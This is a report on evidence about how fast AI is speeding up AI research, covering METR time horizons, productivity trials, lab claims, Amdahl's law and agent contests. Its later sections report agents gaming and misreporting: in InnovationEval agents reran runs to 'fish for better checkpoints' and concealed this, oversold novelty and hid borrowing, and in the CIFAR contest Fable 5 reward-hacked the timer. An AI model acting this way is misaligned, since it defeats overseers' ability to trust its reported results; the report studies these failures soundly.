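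METR has had the same difficulty when assessing models before release. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on evidence from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, and used its own tests as a supplement.

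Time horizons are evidence of whether models can carry out a long chain of steps. On software tasks with a checkable result, models now succeed about half the time, even when the work would take a person days. But even a perfectly measured horizon wouldn't show how much faster AI makes research, which is the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

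### Learning from one game to the next

Tao and Lunt both doubted that models could build on their own experience the way a person does over a week-long project. Epoch AI's July results on EBR-bench, a test that uses the board game Earthborne Rangers, supported their doubts.

Those results are already out of date. Ou's later analysis, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, found that three newer models, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, improved substantially over ten playthroughs, which no earlier model had done. They gained almost as much from practice as people did.

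A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so the models presumably improved by keeping and using a record of earlier games. Lunt's claim that a finished model only applies what it learned in training now looks too strong, unless we count taking good notes as something learned in training. The evidence comes from one game, though, and players find out fairly soon how well a strategy worked, while a researcher may not find out for days that an idea was bad.

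### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

The November update also included tasks that require judgment and that no program can score. METR chose tasks that matter for automating AI research and development. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers graded the designs. Building evaluations is a large part of alignment research, so this task tests almost directly whether AI can do some of that work.

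METR's staff didn't consider any AI-designed evaluation useful, according to Newsroom America, which relays MIT Technology Review's coverage. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two claims seem compatible only if the bar is lower than usefulness, so that a design could be competent without being something METR wants to run. Faisal similarly calls the newest designs promising but not usable. The safest reading is probably that models improved a lot in a year and the best are now close to the standard, but none has designed an evaluation METR would adopt.

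This is harder than it sounds. Suppose a model has to design a test of whether coding agents admit their mistakes. It can write two hundred scenarios and the code to run them in a few minutes. But an agent may do well because it is honest, because it has recognised the test, or because the mistakes in the scenarios are so obvious that no agent would try to hide them. The code will run without errors in all three cases. Somebody has to think of these possibilities and decide which ones matter, and may learn that they got it wrong only months later, when the test fails to predict what agents do at work.

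Some of the shortfall may come from missing context. METR's researchers know which questions they are trying to answer this year and which kinds of test have already disappointed them. A capable outsider who didn't know these things might design something METR had no use for. But missing context can't explain why models also did worse than people on the second judgment task, which was to score philosophical arguments. It is hard to think of anything private to METR that they would have needed to know for that task.

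This result matters for conceptual alignment research, which would need something to sort good arguments from bad ones, as Lean checked proofs in mathematics. If models are worse at this than people, running ten thousand of them for a week may mostly produce a huge backlog of arguments for people to read. Developers also can't safely use such a model's scores as rewards in training, because the model being trained would learn to write the kinds of arguments that the scoring model overrates.

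The judgment tasks also help to distinguish the effect of a task's length from the effect of how easily its results can be checked. Models can complete software tasks that take a person a week, but they are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which takes a person far less time. In June, METR had found a similar contrast within a single model, Claude Mythos 5. It solved software tasks that had been too hard for every public model METR had tested, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

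All of this is based on very few tasks. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish, and one step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" isn't enough to fit a curve to. If the next step is as large, models will be designing useful evaluations within a year or so. It might be smaller, since it may be easier for METR's staff to stop rejecting designs outright than to start adopting them.

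### Clean tasks and real work

Critics of time horizons had long complained that the software tasks are much tidier than real work. Witkin makes this case at length in *Against the METR graph*, drawing much of it from METR's own papers. A program has to be able to score every task, which rules out most work that calls for value judgments. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with others. It rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake seldom ruins the whole attempt. Its surroundings change little unless the agent changes them.

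In their original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues scored the tasks that take people at least a minute on sixteen such "messiness" factors. No model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result, since the messier tasks are more realistic. The figure dates from March 2025, and whether models have been catching up on messy tasks matters more now. According to a review of the paper on the blog emptysqua.re, models improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks.

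METR gave Witkin no comment, but it concedes much of this in its guide to time horizons. It calls the tasks much "cleaner" than most paid work and reports that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole rather than by an automatic score. It also warns readers not to conclude from an eight-hour horizon that AI can automate a job. The eight hours are the time a task would take someone new to the project, such as a new employee or a freelancer. An experienced employee who knows the project would need less time.

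Witkin's other main complaint is the size of that difference. METR's engineers resolved issues in their own code 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired to be timed. METR found those people mainly through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. Each task had perhaps three successful attempts. If the human times are too long, the time horizons calculated from them are also too long.

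How much this matters depends on whether the error is the same for all tasks. If every human time in the suite were ten times too long, models would reach any given horizon about a year later than the chart suggests, because a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings at 3.6 months each. A year's delay matters much less to a forecast for the 2030s than to one for next year. Witkin thinks the error probably isn't uniform. Experts might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, where there is less to save, and then true growth would be slower than METR estimates.

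*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested part of this by allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, which METR's intervals leave out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes a task look shorter than it is if many people gave up on it. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which went against Witkin. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time. Overall, the speed of the trend on METR's tasks seems fairly secure, but not the exact number of hours.

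A newer criticism compares METR's horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their models do at work their own staff assign. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google.

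Naam estimated the longer horizons in this comparison by converting from another index of AI capability, not from METR's measurements, so some of the gap could be conversion error. The 80% level may also be unfair to the models because staff sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could succeed on more than 80% of them.

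*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two models at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The conversion is a less likely explanation for these results.

Naam and METR therefore agree that models do worse at real work than at METR's software tasks, but it is unclear whether real work lags by a fixed amount of time. If models' horizon at real work is 33 times shorter but also doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach today's benchmark level in about a year and a half. Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that the internal horizon grew much more slowly than this between June and October. If so, the gap is widening and the delay will be longer, but four months of data from one company can't settle the question.

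## Coding agents at work: controlled studies and reports from laboratories

A randomised trial can measure how much AI helps people with their jobs, which a benchmark can't do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran in early 2025, when coding tools were much weaker than they are now. METR recruited 16 developers who had each worked on a large open-source project for about five years. The developers listed real tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix and features to add. METR randomly assigned each of 246 tasks, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and the tasks took two hours on average.

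Earlier field experiments counted lines of code or finished tasks. Those counts can rise without anybody getting more done, because AI may write longer code than necessary and people may split one job into several. Becker and colleagues had developers describe each job before random assignment, and then compared only how long the jobs took.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by about 20%. Experts were further off, with those in economics forecasting a 39% reduction and those in machine learning 38%.

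The slowdown finding is now dated. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that it might not apply to other settings or later models, since these developers knew their projects unusually well and the projects had strict standards. The developers also overestimated their speed with AI by about 50%. That error matters more today than the slowdown, because laboratories still often measure AI's help by asking their staff.

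METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers took part again, and AI now cut their time by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, AI cut the time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks the true reduction was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

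Some developers refused to join, and a cut in pay to $50 an hour probably contributed. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose that developer has two such jobs, and eight others that each take two hours by hand and 10% less with AI. AI would cut the total time for all ten jobs from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer withheld the two big jobs, the measured saving would be only 10%.

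The time spent on each task also became hard to measure, because developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials and other designs, but the problem will probably get worse as the tools improve.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

The laboratories have far more data on AI research than METR could collect from volunteers. They also sell the tools, and outsiders can't check most of their figures.

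OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. OpenAI used a taxonomy from Epoch AI to divide the agents' output into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating, and found that output grew in every phase between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and since then agents have taken on much more technical help and monitoring of training runs. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for colleagues whose experiments had broken, and one team stopped holding them.

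High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Share of text is a crude measure, since a decision to drop a project can take one sentence while the code for it takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also states that people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI calculated success only for tasks whose outcome it could establish, so the figures may leave out work that is hard to judge and overstate how well the agents did.

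Based on this evidence, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division of labour. It reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality.

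Some of the tasks were difficult. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two to three days. Anthropic counts such problems among its most open-ended tasks, where Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. "Open-ended" here means that the engineer doesn't know in advance what the answer looks like, but anyone could still check this fix by seeing whether the jobs had stopped crashing.

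Anthropic also tried to measure research judgment. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between Claude's suggestion and what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

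The improvement is probably real, but 64% doesn't mean Claude has better judgment than the researchers. Anthropic picked moments when the human choice had turned out badly, so a model could do well just by suggesting something else. A fair comparison would also include moments when the researcher chose well, and Anthropic says this one isn't like-for-like. Anthropic also still sees large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals.

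In March, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier staff survey, from Anthropic's February risk report, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the claim means AI is as useful as letting every employee do everything at four times the speed, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considers that very unlikely.

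Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, which covers the model's abilities and risks, had already described early claims of independent discoveries that proved smaller on follow-up. It also put AI's effect on Anthropic's overall progress at well short of a doubling, with the effect mainly in engineering rather than research judgment.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By autumn, the estimate was higher. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. On 5 November, it reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about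 twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Access to internal models helped because METR could date a model from when most of Anthropic's staff started using it and include models the company never released.

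The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later rise look steeper than it was. METR's team was not unanimous on the figure of two.

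METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it thinks other non-AI factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. According to Brinsa, another told METR that coding up a single idea used to take a day or two, so researchers skipped some experiments. With AI's help, they now test far more ideas. This kind of help doesn't require AI to have good ideas. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though staff saw signs that it might soon.

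Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers go faster. The missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, but, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out, Anthropic redacted that analysis too. METR also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic stopped this check before METR had reached a conclusion. So the assessment doesn't show whether safety research has sped up as much as the rest.

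The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the old rate of progress. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version of the report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

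### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the progress

Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code as before, and in an informal poll in October they said AI made them about twelve times faster. METR, however, estimates that overall progress is only about twice as fast. These figures can all be roughly right because coding is only part of research.

Suppose a project takes 20 working days. Researchers spend ten writing code, four waiting for training runs, and six deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, those ten days shrink to 1.25. The project now takes 11.25 days, so it is about 1.8 times faster.

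For the general case, call the original time 1 and let *p* be the share of it that AI speeds up, by a factor of *s*. The rest of the work still takes 1 − *p*, and the faster part takes *p*/*s*. The overall speedup is the old time divided by the new:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. As *s* grows, *S* approaches 1 / (1 − *p*) but never exceeds it. In the example, *p* is one half, so even instant coding would only double the speed. The ten days of work that AI didn't speed up now make up 89% of the project. Making coding sixteen times faster instead of eight would save just over half a day more, while halving the time spent on decisions and interpretation would save three days.

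The formula also implies that, for researchers to be four times faster overall, as self-reported, AI would have to speed up at least 75% of what they used to spend their time on. For a factor of twelve, the share is at least 92%.

One weakness of the formula is that it assumes a fixed mix of work. If every project needs as much code as before, code output can rise only as fast as the number of finished projects, so staff who used to spend half their time on code could at most double their code output. Anthropic's staff multiplied theirs by eight, so either they now use code for much more of their research, or much of the new code is worth less than the old code.

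Kwa (2026), a co-author of METR's original paper on time horizons, estimated how much faster the researchers had become, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. In the simplest version of the model, research output is the square root of the amount of code times the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code, with everything else unchanged, therefore gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. The answer stayed near 2.8 when Kwa varied how easily code can replace other work. Kwa then made some allowance for problems with the data and reached a central estimate of about 2.5.

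Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The most obvious objection is that AI writes longer code. In the 2025 trial, the developers for whom METR could make the comparison wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the estimate was very uncertain. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.8 lowers Kwa's estimated speedup from 2.8 to about 2.1. People also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as extra tools that get little use. Nate Rush, one of the leaders of the 2025 trial, suggested that AI might make code 1.5 times as long and that low-value code might account for another factor of two. Those adjustments would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code, and a speedup of about 1.6. Rush also objected more broadly that Kwa had drawn too much from a single metric.

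When researchers work faster, the whole laboratory speeds up by less, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which overall progress is proportional to researcher speed raised to the power 0.55. Under this rule, if researchers work 2.8 times as fast, overall progress is about 1.8 times as fast, close to what METR later found.

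Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's result to estimate how much AI must be speeding up researchers' work. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into its training and how efficiently the training uses it. If progress has doubled but computing power isn't growing any faster, efficiency has to improve two to three times as fast as before. These improvements come from both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and AI speeds up only the work, it has to do so by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. The easiest improvements also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra guesses that the necessary speedup is now around ten, which she finds surprisingly close to the staff's figure of twelve.

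A tenfold speedup is hard to reconcile with what the laboratories describe. By the formula, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of what researchers used to do, but OpenAI and Anthropic both say people still choose the goals and decide which results to trust. The agreement with the staff's own figure is weak support, because that figure comes from emoji votes on Slack, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A smaller speedup would be enough if METR's estimate of overall progress is somewhat too high, or if experiments matter less than Cotra assumes. On the other hand, Kwa's data end in June, and Anthropic's staff have had better models since then.

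### Epoch's test of its own work

How much work is left for people also depends on how much of an agent's output they have to correct. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including coding, data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. They used a list of requirements for each task to grade the results against Epoch's standards for its employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task.

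A score of 65% can be further from success than it sounds. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten about once in 75 attempts. To succeed half the time, it would need a 93% chance of meeting each requirement. Real requirements aren't independent and vary widely in difficulty, but a person still has to find any errors before anyone can use the work.

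The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Epoch had already removed the task of making a basic chart from the test, because Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this task in its daily work.

The models did worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgment. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a graph cluttered with too much information, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one. In research planning, the models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

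GPT-6 Astra also ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. People make this kind of mistake too, but Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. It could have avoided this by checking its setup before drawing a conclusion about the models, which didn't require weeks of work or a new idea. But its code ran without any error that would have prompted it to check.

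## Inventing a training method: InnovationEval and the speed-training contests

OpenAI and Anthropic both report that agents now do much of the work of coding and running experiments, while people decide what is worth trying. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether an agent could do the whole job. Epoch AI asked two agents to invent a training method, then compared their results with a method that people had invented. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

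### The method to match

The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique from a January 2026 paper that neither model had seen. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, designed it to fix a weakness in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In the standard version, called GRPO, each attempt at a question gets a score *r*, such as 1 for a program that passes its tests and 0 for one that fails. Training then makes every word of the attempt more or less likely, depending on how its score compares with the average for all attempts at that question:

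*A* = *r* − mean(*r*)

If two programs out of eight pass, the average is 0.25. *A* is then +0.75 for every word of a passing program and −0.25 for every word of a failing one, even if only one word was wrong. If all eight fail, *A* is zero for every word and the model learns nothing.

SDPO uses the model as its own teacher. After a failed attempt, the model sees some feedback, such as an error message or another attempt that succeeded. It doesn't write a new answer. Instead, the software calculates how likely each word of the old answer would have been if the model had seen the feedback first:

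*A* = log( *p*(word, given question and feedback) / *p*(word, given question) )

Suppose the model writes a program that lists the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback is to leave out *n*. Most of the program is still right, so most of its words stay about as likely and their *A* is near zero. But the probability of the "+ 1" that makes the list include *n* might drop from 0.8 to 0.1, which gives *A* = −2.1. Training then corrects the mistake and leaves the rest mostly alone.

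SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy on competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It also matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. SDPO requires only a small code change, which replaces one formula in standard training software. Researchers already trained models to imitate stronger teachers, and they knew that models can often find their own mistakes once they see an error message. The new idea was to combine these so that no stronger teacher is needed.

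### What the agents produced

Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours each, in a sandbox without internet access. It then measured how much of SDPO's improvement over the baseline each agent had achieved:

share = (agent's score − baseline) / (SDPO's score − baseline)

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over GRPO. But it also made training much slower, and Epoch found that some of the gain came from outside the method itself. At similar training times, the method's own contribution was 15% of SDPO's gain, which would be about one percentage point on the programming problems. Even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

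Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Even identical runs score differently by chance. If their scores have a standard deviation of half a point, the best of ten will on average be about 0.8 points above the true mean, even if the method does nothing. The agents' reasoning shows that both knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all.

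Both agents also oversold the novelty of their work. They described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them, even where their own reasoning showed that they had drawn on it. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but a reader would still have believed that the agents had found something new and useful. Epoch's researchers had to check every result to find out otherwise.

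### Having an idea and carrying it out

By the time Epoch finished its report, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch expected the task to be easier for these models because they no longer had to invent the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account of the work, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several negative experiments. The change it instead presented as its main contribution added little to its score.

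Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original SDPO result, whether they remembered the paper or were given its text.

If the models had lacked only the idea, giving it to them should have closed the gap. Owen and Bye conclude that executing ideas is also a bottleneck. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO became much more stable with two adjustments, one of which makes the teacher change more slowly than the student. Somebody who tried only the basic formula might see poor results and abandon the method. Reproducing a paper can be hard for people too, so it would help to know how a human researcher would do with the same text and budget.

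This makes the first result harder to interpret. An agent that thinks of a good method, implements it badly and drops it gets the same score as one that never thought of it.

### Muon and the knobs

Other tests use public contests to train a small neural network as fast as possible. Each trial in these contests costs much less to run. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model on eight GPUs until it predicts unseen text to a fixed standard. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

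In April, METR (2026) sorted these records by how deep the idea was and where it came from. It classed one, a new optimiser called Muon, as a breakthrough. An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Ordinary updates can change a matrix of parameters a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest, and Muon makes the changes more even. Developers have since used it to train far larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

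Muon is an algorithmic invention because it changes the training procedure in a new way. Tuning changes only the procedure's settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Much work falls between the two, such as combining published techniques or borrowing one from another field. Inventions are often more valuable because they can help with other models, while the best settings for one small network may be useless for the next.

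Most of the human progress didn't come from invention either. METR estimates that imported techniques made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ones 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times, which together account for the whole speedup of about 31 times. Invention became more common once contestants had used up the easy imports, and a third of the records after the first twenty came from inventions.

AI systems shared credit for four of the 77 records. METR rated none of them as deep, though one system found that the software had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show that AI has shallower ideas than people, and METR notes that a random handful of recent human records would look much the same.

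METR then ran its own agents on the contest, starting from a March record of about 86 seconds. In July, METR (2026) reported six runs that cost up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR re-tested their solutions. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. From interviews with two leading contestants, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement. At that rate, $10,000 would buy about 4%.

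METR calls the budget at which people catch up with an agent its "expenditure horizon". This was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, so the agents were competitive on small budgets but fell behind on larger ones. The dollar figures are very rough. If 1% of human progress costs $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR counted the cost of the agents' experiments, which made up most of their costs in most runs, but left out the modest amounts people spent on computing.

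The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the two newest models' ideas were good enough to accept, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing each step of training. Other changes, such as freezing part of the network just before it reached the target, depended too closely on exactly where that target was set. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of which differed only in a few settings. One of the human contestants told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

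### How much the agents copied

In May, agents beat the human record in another version of the contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds and lets contestants change little except the optimiser and its settings. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for automated research, let Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work on it for two weeks. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, needed 2,930 steps, compared with the human baseline of 2,990. The improvement could have come from invention or from copying, but Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) largely settles which.

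The agents had access to other people's submissions throughout. Claude's record relied on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contestant had posted. Claude found it only after Prime Intellect restarted the agent and it downloaded the latest submissions. Shortly before the final run, people had overtaken both agents. In *the era of (auto) research*, a talk about the project, Bakouch (2026) recalled telling the agents to take the human records of the last few weeks and try to improve on them.

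The main ideas therefore came from people, and the agents contributed tuning, new combinations and the removal of parts that weren't helping. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check in a separate run, neither agent could improve the baseline.

This didn't show whether agents needed to see the latest human work. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, reports 153 runs with 18 models, all without internet access. The runs started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726 after almost nine days, which closed 82% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%.

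So the best agents can make a lot of progress without looking at current submissions. But no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones, which the models may have learned in training. Most models found similar ideas, and the stronger ones got further because they ran better experiments. They reran tests with borderline results, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, and removed parts that no longer helped. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that hurt results separately but improved them together.

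Agents did much worse on NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology. According to Prime Intellect, the agents had about 2.7 days on one eight-GPU machine, without internet access, and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. Time may explain part of the difference, because Fable 5 had closed only 41% of the gap in Prime Intellect's contest after its first day. The two tests also measure progress against different stretches of human work, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

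Fable 5's record in the CIFAR contest shows how useful an idea borrowed from other contests can be. The aim is to train a network on a single GPU, as fast as possible, to recognise small pictures with 94% accuracy. Fable 5 cut the record from 1.98 seconds to 1.83, mainly by starting with shrunken pictures and moving to full-sized ones later. People had long done this in contests with larger pictures, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR records. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had considered the idea but never tried it. In one run, Opus 4.8 wrongly assumed that a known solution already used it.

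Fable 5 also engaged in reward hacking. The evaluators' timer showed a 22% improvement, partly because the model had moved some of the work outside the timed part of the run. It also added an untimed 60-second pause to let the GPU cool down. Without these tricks, the improvement was 7.6%.

### Why a score wasn't enough

In mathematics, reliable checks helped agents prove famous theorems. The training contests also provide a quick score, but the agents mostly tuned and recombined existing methods. Lack of ability can't fully explain this difference, since Fable 5 also found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, although a mathematician chose that problem.

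One difference is that a proof that almost works doesn't settle a conjecture, and people had already tried the standard methods on the famous ones. In a speedrun, saving a few steps improves the score, so an agent can keep making small adjustments without ever needing a new idea. But the agents in InnovationEval and Prime Intellect's novelty run were explicitly asked for new methods and still didn't find any that worked well.

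Training results also accumulate less reliably than mathematical ones. A proved lemma stays true whatever else goes into the proof, but a change that speeds up one training recipe may do nothing in the next. In the August contest, for example, the model Kimi K3 found that a new improvement had made two parts of its previous record useless.

Failures can be misleading as well. Early in the May contest, the agents gave up on an existing optimiser called SOAP, probably too soon. By the final run, it was part of both agents' best recipes. The agents often tested new optimisers without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate. Skipping this step is a particular problem for inventions, because a new method starts out untuned and has to compete with one that people have been improving for months or years. Fable 5.1 may have made the same mistake when it gave up on SDPO.

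The scores are also noisy, because the same training recipe can produce a slightly different network on each run, while Lean gives the same answer every time it checks a proof. Averaging over runs reduces the noise slowly, so an agent needs about four times as many runs to detect an improvement half as large. Prime Intellect's contest in August dealt with this by requiring eight runs on fixed random seeds and a margin that a recipe would pass by luck only about once in a thousand attempts. Most of the agents there measured the noise and used those measurements to plan better experiments, whereas the agents in InnovationEval exploited the noise to make their results look better.

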